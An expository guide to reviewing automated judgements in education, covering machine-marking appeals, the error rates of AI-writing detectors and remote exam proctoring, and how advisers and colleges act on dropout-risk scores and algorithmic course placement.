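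The institution should decide beforehand whether a review can lower a student's mark. If it can, some students with a real error will be afraid to ask for one. Ruling out reductions means students have nothing to lose by asking, but ordinary differences between markers will then push marks up, because only increases count. Protecting the mark is fairer when no person has marked the work before, since the student is asking for human marking that others may already have had.

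A single error justifies rechecking a whole batch if its cause could affect other students. A batch is all the answers that one version of the software marked for the same question. For example, if the software lost the second page of one scan, staff should check every two-page answer and hold back the results until they have finished.

If a large error has no known cause, the institution could first have someone blind-mark 60 similar answers. If the machine's marks are badly wrong on two or more, the institution should re-mark the batch. If only one is badly wrong, it should check another 60. If none is, the true rate is probably below 5%, which could still mean 100 students in a batch of 2,000. For a final exam, a sample of 300 with no badly wrong marks would lower that limit to about 1%, or 20 students, and would take 50 hours at 10 minutes per answer.

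Reviewers should keep a running count of small errors. If 10 students win reviews on the same question and all 10 marks were too low, the errors are unlikely to be due to chance, even if each mark changed by only a point or two.

A recheck will also find marks that are too high. Lowering them before results come out is fair to everyone. Once students have accepted university places based on those marks, the institution can reasonably leave the marks unchanged and fix the software before the next exam.

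## Verifying a flag for cheating

Re-marking an essay can settle a dispute over its grade but not an accusation of cheating, because a chatbot's essay may deserve the same grade as a student's own. The reviewer has to find out how the student produced the work. AI-text detectors prompt such enquiries by flagging writing that resembles a language model's, and remote exam monitoring does so by flagging what students do in front of their webcams. The AI Act lists this monitoring as high-risk.

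### What the flags measure

A detector analyzes only the text. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, the detector GPTZero relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much this varies through the text. Two rivals, Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to distinguish AI writing from human writing. All three respond to style, so an honest student with an unusually predictable style could get a high score. Even a correct flag does not prove misconduct if the course allows help from AI.

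A plagiarism checker can show a reviewer the passage that a student may have copied. AI detectors cannot cite such evidence, as Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. When a detector highlights a paragraph, the reviewer has nothing to compare it with.

Exam monitoring gives the reviewer more evidence because it produces a recording. Bloomberg Law's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* reports that the software for California's online bar exam flagged anomalies such as leaving the test area or putting food within view. The software also flagged candidates for where they looked. A reviewer can see from the clip that a candidate looked left for eight seconds, but usually can't tell whether the candidate was reading notes or thinking.

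### Two thousand essays

Suppose 2,000 students each submit an essay for a course that forbids AI writing. A chatbot wrote 100 of the essays, and the detector catches 80 of them. The number of honest students it also flags depends on its false positive rate:

| | 1% false positives | 4% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written essays flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Honest essays flagged | 19 | 76 |
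| Total flags | 99 | 156 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 19% | 49% |

At 4%, a flagged student is about as likely to be innocent as guilty.

The base rate may be higher than 5%. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports figures from Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities. Between October 2025 and April 2026, 53.6% of Australian submissions used some AI, and 10% were more than 80% AI-written. With a base rate of 10% and a 1% false positive rate, only about 10% of flags would be wrong. But Turnitin's figures come from a detector, so they include its mistakes.

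Errors also add up over a year. If each honest student submits eight essays and the detector wrongly flags 1% of these essays at random, about 8% of honest students, or nearly 150, will get at least one false flag. If the errors depend on writing style instead, the detector will wrongly flag fewer students, but it will flag them repeatedly. A second flag on the same student is then weak evidence of cheating, because the student's style may have caused both flags.

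### How often current detectors are wrong

Three tests from 2026 cover the main kinds of text. Epoch AI ran the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages from before 2022 and on new AI text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel checked essays that applicants to an American master's programme wrote before ChatGPT existed (*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, 2026). Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had an AI model refine or write abstracts for 642 published papers, then ran the results through a "humaniser", software that disguises AI text (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026).

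| Text | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human passages (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% |
| Applicants before ChatGPT (Isley and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Human abstracts refined by AI (Karr and colleagues) | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| AI text from a basic prompt (Epoch AI) | 100% | 99% |
| AI text imitating a given author (Epoch AI) | 90% | 89% |
| AI text after a humaniser (Karr and colleagues) | 2–3% | 4% |

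On unedited human writing, these two products now have lower error rates than the 1% in the example. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. The applicants' essays are the closest match to coursework. Their error rates are per applicant, and each applicant wrote at least five essays. Epoch AI found no errors in 495 passages, but that is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6%, and the passages were by 99 established writers, not students.

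Other settings and products do much worse. Originality.ai flagged 19 of Epoch AI's human passages (3.8%), 16 of them fiction. GPTZero's error rate per essay rose about tenfold when Isley and colleagues also counted its less confident verdicts and its "mixed" label (part human, part AI). Free detectors can be useless. BFI's brief *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), which summarises a 2025 paper of the same title by Jabarian and Imas, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide how many false positives it will tolerate before choosing a detector. Of the tools they tested, only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy. On the course with 2,000 essays, that limit would mean nine or ten wrongly flagged students.

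The evidence on how AI detectors treat non-native writers has changed since 2023. That year, researchers found that detectors labelled more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes this finding and reports that the same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Isley and colleagues tested newer commercial detectors and found no higher error rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

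That reassurance does not apply to every product. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026, *Style as a Confound*) ran 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had written before ChatGPT. The detectors' false positive rates on the same texts ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by a person raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. Chambers and Kelley found that a detector flagged 1.9% of posts in autism forums, compared with 1.5% of other posts. That detector dates from 2019, so the result is a reason to test current products on autistic students' writing, but it does not measure those products' bias.

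A university can run such tests on its own archive. If a detector flags none of 1,000 essays that non-native students submitted before November 2022, its false positive rate for that group is probably below 0.3%. More recent essays are unsuitable because nobody knows which involved AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts, and Karr and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference was due to error. The university also has to check that privacy law allows it to send students' work to an outside company.

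Human writing edited by AI is the biggest unsolved problem. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–15, but after an AI model refined them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The model was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human, so a student who only has commas corrected may run a lower risk. But *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that older versions of three commercial detectors flagged 32–65% of human texts after "extremely minor" AI edits. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title because detectors flagged too many human-written reviews that AI had only polished.

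If the course allows AI polishing and 300 of the 1,900 honest students use it, the detector would flag between 114 and 240 of them at the rates in the table. It would also flag 1% of the other 1,600 honest students, for a total of 130 to 256 wrong flags alongside the 80 correct ones. A course that allows AI polishing therefore should not use a detector to look for AI writing.

### California's bar exam: 3,190 flags and 47 violations

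In October 2020, California held its exam for would-be lawyers online. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* gives the results of the monitoring:

| Stage | Candidates | Share of those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the exam | 8,920 | |
| Flagged for review | 3,190 | 100% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 14% |
| Violation affirmed by 8 January 2021 | 47 | 1.5% |

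Six cases were still pending. Bloomberg Law's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020) puts the number of candidates at 9,301. On either count, the software flagged more than a third of them, so the flags barely narrowed the search. At 10 minutes per candidate, a first look at the 3,190 flagged recordings would take about 530 hours.

Human review worked in the sense that staff dropped 86% of the flags before accusing anyone. More troublingly, the state bar upheld only about one in nine of the notices it sent, although ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that it sent them only to candidates it believed had broken the rules. Before the bar decided, candidates could respond, and many blamed technical faults. Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar* explains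 that managers also rewatched the videos and needed "clear and convincing evidence" to affirm a notice. Watching the clip that the software selected was evidently not enough to identify a violation reliably.

These figures do not measure how many candidates were innocent. A reviewer may drop a case because the recording shows a harmless event or because the recording is unclear. The figures also exclude candidates who cheated without triggering a flag.

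### Referrals at Australian Catholic University

In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reported that Australian Catholic University (ACU) registered nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024. According to internal documents, about 90% concerned AI. ACU called the figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

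The figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else. If those 600 made up half of the confirmed breaches, there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches, yet about 4,500 referrals were not dismissed. Either the internal figures are wrong, as ACU maintains, or more than 3,000 cases ended in some other way or were still open. ACU would not say how many students it had wrongly accused. The law firm MinterEllison, in *AI in academic investigations*, treats the dismissed quarter as students wrongly identified by AI detection, but that quarter includes every kind of referral, and some may have been dismissed only because the evidence was thin.

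In 2024, ACU gave staff a sound written rule: Turnitin's AI score could not be the only evidence for an allegation, and the university would dismiss cases without other signs of AI use. The university says it dismissed such cases immediately. But emails and documents obtained by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, indicate that ACU regularly relied on the score alone. One paramedic student supplied dozens of pages to show that he had not used AI. When he asked for the university's additional evidence, it sent him his own assignment without the highlighting.

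Delay did harm even when the outcome was right. ACU took six months to clear Madeleine, a nursing student, and meanwhile marked her transcript "results withheld". She believes this is partly why she did not get a graduate job. Other students said that investigators knew little about their degrees, and integrity officers asked some for their internet search histories. ACU has since stopped asking for search histories and expressed regret for the delays.

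### From a flag to a finding

Staff who receive a flag should record it only as a reason to investigate. It should not go on the student's file, hold back a mark or appear on a transcript. Staff also need to know what the percentage in the report means. The report on the paramedic student's essay attributed 84% of the text to AI, which a hurried reader could mistake for an 84% chance that he cheated.

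The next step is to find evidence that does not come from the detector. A second detector is a poor substitute, because it may respond to the same features of style. In tests by Karr and colleagues, both Pangram and GPTZero gave higher scores to texts with more long words and academic words. A lecturer's sense that an essay "sounds like AI" is not much better. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays, half of which GPTZero classified as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were AI-written, GPTZero classified about a third as human-written.

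| Evidence | What would support the flag | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts and version history | Long, finished passages arrive in one paste | The student wrote in another program |
| References | Cited works do not exist | A citation tool made an error |
| Conversation about the work | The student cannot explain the main argument | Nerves, a disability or a long delay |
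| Exam recording and answers | Notes are visible, or answers match another candidate's | Permitted notes, or the same textbook |

One kind of evidence is seldom enough, as an example with invented rates shows. Of the 156 flagged students in the 4% column, 80 used a chatbot and 76 did not. If 70% of the first group and 10% of the second cannot explain their essay's argument, a university that relied on that evidence alone would punish 56 students who used a chatbot and about 8 who didn't. If it also required a suspicious version history, which 80% of chatbot users and 10% of honest students have, it would punish 45 who used a chatbot and about one who didn't. The extra requirement misses 11 more cheats, which is reasonable if a finding can end a degree. For this to work, the two checks must be independent. A student who wrote the essay offline months ago might fail both for innocent reasons.

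At an hour per case, 156 enquiries take 156 hours. If the university does not have that much time, it should open fewer enquiries, starting with the essays that count most towards a degree, and drop the other flags. Leaving students under suspicion until somebody has time to investigate is worse than letting some cheats through.

Before any meeting, the student should receive everything the decision-maker will see: the report, the highlighted passages, the detector's name and version, its known error rates, and the other evidence. For an exam, that includes the clip and the few minutes before and after it. MinterEllison likewise advises universities to let students challenge AI-generated evidence and to give them time to prepare a response. The university has to prove its case. Students can supply notes and drafts if they have them, but they haven't broken a rule if they don't keep drafts.

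Someone other than the lecturer who referred the case should decide it. This person should know the subject and read the essay and the other evidence before seeing the detector's score. An appeal should go to a third person, who can overturn the finding because it is wrong, not only because someone skipped a step. Otherwise the student is in the same position as England's pupils in 2020, whose schools could not appeal solely on the ground that a grade was wrong. Penalties should not take effect until any appeal is over.

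When a case ends without a finding, the university should remove the allegation from the student's record but keep an anonymous entry with the reason. Three categories would be enough: the work was the student's own, the help was permitted, or the evidence was insufficient. ACU and California published totals that merge these outcomes, so readers can't use them to work out how often the software was wrong.

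### Robin Pocornie's complaint about Proctorio

For some students, the software fails before the exam begins, so they have no flag to contest. Robin Pocornie, a master's student at VU Amsterdam, took exams in 2020–21 with Proctorio, which used a webcam to check that a face was present. She received messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and said the program repeatedly shut her out during exams. She suspected that it failed to detect her because she is Black, and took her case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding.

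In December 2022, the Institute gave an interim ruling in Pocornie's favour. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) explains the reasoning. Pocornie could not inspect the software, so the Institute let her rely on general evidence. Research showed that face detection tends to work less well on darker skin, and both sides agreed that the software had sometimes inconvenienced her. These facts created a presumption of discrimination, which the university had to rebut. It had not yet done so, because the supplier's research was secret and the university's own data did not properly compare her with other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce more evidence.

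The final ruling, in October 2023, found no bias against Pocornie because the university had by then shown that she had no more trouble logging in than other students, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023). The Institute attributed her problems to an unstable connection and her glasses. It added that Proctorio or similar software could well discriminate in another situation.

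Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) criticises the Institute for judging her case in isolation. The digital rights group had disputed the university's statistical report, which was written by one of the university's own professors. The criticism is reasonable, because one person's logins provide little evidence about a group. If face detection failed for 10% of dark-skinned students and 5% of others, a student with one failure in ten logins would look ordinary in either group. A university would need to compare more than 400 students from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

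Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did not blame the university for failing to test the software first, because the pandemic had put it under pressure. A university that buys such a system today could hardly use that excuse. The Institute did find that the university discriminated by taking seven months to deal with the student's complaint. The student ombudsman had declined to consider it and had not directed her to the right body. VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) contains an apology and a promise to review its complaints procedure and remote testing. A simple remedy is to name one office that must accept complaints about exam software, including from students who have not been accused of anything.

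### Keeping a detector or switching it off

Detectors help staff choose efficiently which essays to investigate. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, 99 hours of enquiries would reach 80 students who used a chatbot, while the same hours spent on students chosen at random would reach about five. Without a detector, staff will still suspect students, and may lower their marks without telling them or giving them a hearing. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied used no detector, yet it admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often than similar applicants whose essays were not AI-written, and staff gave lower ratings to essays they believed to be AI-written.

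In Australia, UNSW Sydney considers AI detectors too unreliable to establish misconduct alone and uses them only to support educators' judgement, according to iTnews' *UNSW reveals new measures to deal with AI cheating*. The University of Melbourne also says that Turnitin's score is not definitive proof, and its policy required other evidence. However, its students' union, UMSU, describes a hearing that began without any other evidence the student could answer. The student was asked only why their writing might have come up as AI-generated. The university dropped the case a week later.

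One argument for switching off AI detectors is that a student who has AI polish an honest draft is far more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole essay and then runs it through a humaniser. Karr and colleagues still allow that a detector could be one input among several, but it becomes less useful as more students learn to evade it. ACU (2025) told staff that it would pilot turning off Turnitin's AI indicator from 17 March 2025, and that lecturers who suspected AI use should submit other evidence. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences stopped monitoring exams remotely from 2022–23, except for some students whose programme requires them to study abroad (AUAS's *Online Proctoring*).

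Changing the assessment can remove the need for a flag. The University of Sydney allows AI in some assessments, and UNSW is sorting its assessments by whether students can, can't or must use AI. A supervised exam on campus can replace a monitored one at home, though students who cannot travel will still need an alternative.

A university should keep a text detector only if the course forbids AI editing as well as AI writing, the detector wrongly flags less than 0.5% of the university's own old essays, and staff have an hour to review each flag. Remote monitoring that flags a third of candidates, as California's did, needs narrower rules before anyone uses it again.

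Lecturers will still accuse students of cheating after a university stops using a detector. Six months after ACU switched off its detector, a student there complained online of being accused of using AI to invent a patient's heart rate. The university needs the same evidence, disclosure and second decision-maker for a lecturer's suspicion as for a detector's flag.

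## Acting on a prediction that a student will struggle

When software flags a student for cheating, a reviewer can look for evidence because the alleged act is in the past. When software predicts that a student will drop out, no such evidence exists yet, and an adviser who responds well will make the prediction false. The adviser's job is therefore more to find out what is going wrong and offer useful help than to confirm the prediction.

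### How records become a risk score

An early warning system uses records such as marks and attendance to predict which students will fail or leave. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Each year, the state trained new models on older pupils whose results it already knew. The models estimated each current pupil's probability of graduating on time from more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income, race and school size. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on pupils who were in that grade between 2011 and 2016. Even the youngest were due to graduate in spring 2020, so the training data contained little about the effects of pandemic school closures.

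DEWS then turned the probability into a label. It added and subtracted a margin of about 0.03 and compared the resulting range with a cut-off of 0.785. A pupil who scored 0.74 had a range of 0.71 to 0.77, entirely below the cut-off, and got a "high risk" label. At 0.76 the range included the cut-off, so the label was "moderate", and at 0.82 the range was above it, so the label was "low". DEWS labelled about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate. Schools received the results as a list of names marked red, yellow or green, according to *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) by The Markup, a news site that investigates technology.

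DEWS was good at ranking pupils. Given one pupil who would graduate on time and one who would not, it scored the first higher about 80% of the time. But nearly 70% of pupils with a red label graduated on time, and the scores consistently understated pupils' chances of doing so. A school could sensibly use the scores to decide which pupils to talk to first, but not to tell parents how likely their child is to graduate on time.

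### What an adviser should do with the score

Suppose a system warns an adviser that Leo, a first-year student, is likely to leave. The prediction is based on records that he has not opened the course website for 12 days and has missed a quiz. The adviser should first check the data, because Leo's lecturer may have moved the materials to another site, or Leo may have taken the quiz on paper.

Next, the adviser should ask what the score leaves out. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* points out that models often lack data on family support and on how welcoming a campus is. Advisers at Georgia State University recorded many other gaps in notes that Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Discretion in the Loop*. One student had missed an appointment while trying to recover a refund that had gone to the wrong bank. Another had not attended classes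 and said they did not have the books. A third had a health condition and needed classrooms close together.

An adviser is unlikely to learn such things by opening with "our system says you are at risk". A better start is "I noticed you haven't been on the course site lately. How is it going?" Any help the adviser offers should fit the answer. If Leo needs a book loan, study skills sessions would waste his time. He should be free to decline any offer.

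Finally, the adviser should record whether the data were right, what help Leo accepted and what happened by the end of term. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on DEWS scores and collected no systematic data on what they did in response. Without those data, nobody can tell whether schools did too little or chose the wrong kind of help.

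Schechtman and colleagues also tested whether the Georgia State advisers were using information that the records lacked. They paired students with similar records and checked whether the advisers' actions still predicted how the students later did. Five of the 20 kinds of action did, and those five made up two-thirds of all the actions advisers took. The result is consistent with expert judgement but does not prove it, because the students' own plans could also explain the pattern. For example, students who already plan to return next term are more likely to ask for help with their timetable.

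### Capacity and missed students

Suppose 1,500 of a university's 10,000 students will leave unless somebody helps them. The tool flags 1,000 students, and 400 of them are among those 1,500. The other 600 would have stayed anyway, and the tool misses 1,100 students who will leave without help. The flags are still informative, because 40% of flagged students would leave, compared with 12% of the rest.

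Now suppose lecturers and advisers refer 400 students on their own initiative, including 100 whom the tool has also flagged:

| Who noticed the student | Students | Would leave | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool and staff | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| Tool only | 900 | 335 | 37% |
| Staff only | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Nobody | 8,700 | 980 | 11% |

The referrals add 120 leavers whom the tool missed. At half an hour per student, speaking to all 1,300 takes 650 hours instead of 500. If advisers have only 250 hours, they can see 500 students. Choosing 500 of the tool's flags at random would reach about 200 leavers, while seeing all 400 referrals and 100 other flagged students would reach about 222. The gain is small, but staff referrals also bring in students whose troubles do not appear in any database.

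Staff can only refer students they know. In *Human versus Machine*, Akmanchi, Bird and Castleman compared how accurately advisers and a machine-learning model predicted the quality of the college each student would enrol in. The students were in a national programme for high-achieving, lower-income students in the United States. The advisers were slightly more accurate overall, but mainly for students they had more contact with. For the others, the model did about as well, although the advisers had much more information. The study found no evidence that either was biased against vulnerable groups. A university could therefore rely more on the tool for students no adviser has met, and more on advisers' judgement for students they see often.

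The number of students an adviser knows depends on their caseload. Georgia State cut its ratio from 700 students per adviser to 300, and to about 150 in the programme that Schechtman and colleagues studied. At those ratios, a university with 10,000 students would need about 14, 33 and 67 advisers. If it buys the software but keeps 14 advisers, it leaves out the smaller caseloads that were part of Georgia State's approach.

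Even when advisers talk to the right student, the student may still leave. If advisers reach all 520 leavers whom the tool or staff noticed and help one in ten to stay, the university keeps 52 students and spends 12.5 hours for each one. The tool will then look less accurate than it was, because 40 of the 400 students it correctly flagged will have stayed. A model trained on these results the next year may rate similar students as low risk. If the university records who received help, analysts can take this into account.

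### Trials of contacting students

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of a red label by comparing pupils just on either side of the line between yellow and red, who were otherwise almost identical. They estimated that the red label raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12. The estimate is weak evidence about pupils far from the line, including those with the lowest scores.

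The Georgia State programme combined alerts with regular reviews of students' degree plans and intensive advising. In a randomised trial there with 1,037 students, it raised the graduation rate by 7% after six years. But the trial found no significant benefit at any of the 10 other universities it covered. Across all 10,946 students, 70% of both the programme and control groups had earned a degree after six years, according to Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of a randomized controlled trial*.

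Georgia State may have succeeded because the programme suited its existing advising system, while many of the others struggled to keep advisers and maintain low caseloads. The result could also be luck, because even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of 11 universities would show a significant improvement. Students at Georgia State also had higher marks and more credits after four years, which makes luck less likely but does not rule it out.

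Lighter support has done no better. In a Dutch randomised experiment, Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues found that giving student counsellors accurate risk information did not reduce dropout (*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*). In *Keeping an Eye on Students*, Berens, Henao and colleagues (2026) found that emails warning students at a German university about their dropout risk had no significant effect on average. Some active students, particularly outside science and technology, registered for up to two fewer exams and got slightly better grades. Inactive students did not respond, and in highly structured programmes the probability of dropping out rose slightly. The trial ran from March 2018 to June 2019, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2025), so it predates the latest tools.

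Two English universities tested whether emailing and phoning students works better than emailing alone (TASO's *New report using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions*). Wonkhe's *Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit* reports that engagement afterwards was almost identical with and without the call, but that students said in interviews that the calls made them feel they mattered to the university. Every student in the trials received at least an email, so the results cannot show whether the emails themselves helped.

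In Australia, Curtin University randomised support for first-year students in 2024. The highest-risk group had used the course website fewer than 10 times in the first fortnight, according to Times Higher Education's *Beyond saving* (2025), and contacting them made no difference. Medium-risk students who were contacted became more likely to withdraw. Curtin University's *One size doesn’t fit all* interprets this as a benefit, because leaving early avoids fees and stress. That may be right, but the messages may instead have discouraged students who could have passed. The trial's administrative data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The university could find out by asking students, a year after they withdrew, whether they were glad they had left.

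ACSES, an Australian research centre on student equity, based its guide *Promising Practices for Equity Practitioners* (2024) on the trial. The guide recommends emailing and texting students with 10 to 15 clicks by week 3, and testing other approaches for those with fewer. ACSES estimates that this takes less than 15 minutes per student. In a second Curtin trial, which Ho, Carson and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Post-trial review report*, staff identified 901 of 1,800 commerce students as at risk. Contacting all of them at 15 minutes each would take 225 hours, and flagging half the students does little to help staff decide where to start.

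*Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) reports the most encouraging recent result. At a large university in New Zealand, it matched 1,859 students who received AI-guided support with similar students who did not, using risk scores from the same point in time. The supported students failed fewer courses and got higher grades. However, the study was not a randomised trial, and if students who accept help are more determined than others with the same score, they might have done better than those others even without support.

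### Steering a student towards an easier course

An unnecessary offer of help takes a few minutes of Leo's time. If an adviser uses the same score to talk him out of engineering, an error could change his career, and he may never learn that software influenced the advice. The AI Act probably also treats offering help differently from moving a student to a lower level.

More than 500 American institutions used Navigate, advising software made by EAB. It showed advisers whether a student had a high, moderate or low risk of dropping out within their chosen subject. A function called Major Explorer showed how that risk might fall if the student switched to a "less risky" subject. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reported that, in data from four public universities, the software rated Black students high risk at two to four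 times the rate of white students. Most of the universities The Markup examined used race as an input, and staff rarely learned how the software calculated the scores.

Experts told The Markup that this design was likely to push Black students out of science and maths. The Markup did not measure how many students changed subject because of a score. Texas A&M removed the scores from advisers' screens and asked EAB for models that do not use race, while the University of Houston changed nothing. Removing race may not be enough, because postcode, high school and family income can together act as a proxy for it.

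Even with better data, a lower predicted risk in another subject would not mean that a particular student would be happier or more successful there. Georgia State's notes describe a better approach. When a student who hoped to study nursing was struggling with maths, the adviser explained what grades the nursing programme required, "without being discouraging". The student could then decide with accurate information.

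### Algorithmic placement at seven colleges

When a college has to put students in one class or another, the realistic alternative to an algorithm is sometimes a test. Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024) compared the two in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, a randomised trial with 12,526 students at community colleges in New York State. The algorithm used information such as school grades, placement test scores and years since leaving school to predict a student's chance of getting at least a C in the college-level course. Students whose predicted chance was below a cut-off went into a remedial course, which costs money but earns no credit towards a degree.

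Teaching staff set the cut-offs before the trial, using spreadsheets that showed how many students each choice would place in the college-level course and how many of them would pass. In one illustration, the test placed 40% of students in college English and 60% of them passed. With a cut-off of 45%, the algorithm would place 75% there, and 60% of them would still pass. In a year with 1,000 students, passes would rise from 240 to 450, but failures would rise from 160 to 300 even though the pass rate stayed the same.

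In the trial, the algorithm changed 55% of English placements, nine in ten of them upwards, and 23% of maths placements, two-thirds of them upwards. Enrolment in college-level English during the first term rose by about 14 percentage points, and the share of students who passed it rose by 7, so roughly half of the extra students passed. Students earned more college credits overall, took fewer remedial ones and saved an average of $150. Students whom only the algorithm would have placed in the college-level course had a pass rate at least 10 percentage points higher than those whom only the test would have placed there.

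The algorithm placed more students from every group in college-level courses. The gains were larger for women than men in maths, and for Black students than white students in English, but smaller for Hispanic than white students in maths. These results show that a prediction can widen students' access to courses as well as restrict it, at least when it replaces a weak test and staff choose the cut-off carefully.

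About 8% of students got a lower maths placement than the test would have given them, and 6% got a lower English placement. A tutor could read those students' files first, although the trial did not test whether a tutor could improve individual placements.

A prediction that a student will fail the standard class does not show that a remedial course would help. Bergman and colleagues estimated that only 10% of students benefited from remediation in maths and 6% in English. A student with a 40% chance of passing the standard class may therefore still be better off in it. The college with the maths placement software could let students decline the foundation class and take the standard one with extra tutoring. If many of them pass, the college should lower the cut-off.

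### Is an offer of help really low-risk?

A mistaken flag from an early warning system can do more harm than an unnecessary email if anyone treats the student differently because of it. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction carries on the old stigma of the "dropout" no matter how accurate it is. One student who had attended schools in Milwaukee told The Markup that such labels can make people "feel less than" others (*We're Not Living a Predicted Life*, 2023).

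Some of the evidence on DEWS seems contradictory. The Markup reported that the state's own analysis had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils. Yet Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were more accurate for non-white pupils. White pupils who scored about 0.35 and non-white pupils who scored about 0.6 both graduated roughly 80% of the time. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore put white pupils ahead of non-white pupils with the same real risk.

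Both can be true if the false alarm rate means the share of future graduates who get a red label. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 pupils in each group:

| | Will not graduate on time | Red labels | Right | Wrong | Graduates wrongly labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 250 | 400 | 180 | 220 | 29% |
| Group B | 60 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 4% |

A red label is right more often in group A (45% against 33%), but future graduates in that group are about seven times as likely to get one. If the label brings tutoring, the main worry is that pupils in group A get worse priority scores than other pupils with equal needs. If teachers respond to the label by expecting less of pupils, most of the harm falls on group A. A school cannot judge whether the system is fair without knowing how its staff use the labels.

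Perdomo and colleagues' comparison of red and yellow labels is a partial test of whether labels harm pupils by lowering teachers' expectations. If the red label had seriously lowered expectations, pupils who barely qualified for it should have graduated less often than those who narrowly missed it. The estimate makes a fall of more than about 2 percentage points unlikely. But the pupils who missed it had a yellow label, which may carry its own stigma, and graduation rates do not measure how a child feels. The German emails and the Curtin withdrawals are further reasons not to assume that contact is harmless.

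Flagging some students can also give staff false confidence about the rest. Times Higher Education's *Student well-being ‘nudges’ have ‘no measurable impact’* reported on British trials of automated well-being messages, in which there was little overlap between the students whom the software identified as having low well-being and those who had reported it in a survey at enrolment. If staff assume that an unflagged student is fine, the tool may leave that student worse off.

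One way to avoid labelling pupils is to help whole schools. In Wisconsin, five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts, and pupils' individual records added little to predictions based on their school and district. Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing schools instead of pupils would have directed help at least as well. This approach would miss struggling pupils in successful schools, so teachers there would still need a way to refer them. The researchers warn against applying the finding to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

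### How a student can see, correct or refuse a score

At Georgia State, advisers could see the risk level but students could not. In the EU and the UK, data protection law lets students ask for a copy of their personal data, which would normally include a risk score. They can also have factual errors corrected, which is straightforward for a missing mark. A student cannot prove that a prediction about next year is false, but can ask the university to recalculate it with the right data and add a note about anything the calculation left out.

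The Open University, a British distance-learning university, was early to write rules for acting on such predictions. Its OU Analyse system covered more than 45,000 students in 2015–16 and gave tutors one simple indicator of engagement, according to the Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental body that promotes distance education. Students helped to shape the university's first policy on such data, which dates from 2014. In an explanation for students in its *Ethical use of Student Data for Learning Analytics Policy*, the university promised to be open about how and why it used different types of information.

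The Open University's *Data Ethics Policy* (2023) replaced those rules. It covers AI and other large-scale data science that leads to action aimed at particular people or groups. Staff must follow a set process to assess the ethical impact, and an internal group can decline to approve proposals referred to it. The university must also be able to explain how it uses data in terms that students understand. These checks are useful before a tool goes live, but the policy itself contains no procedure for students to dispute or refuse a score.

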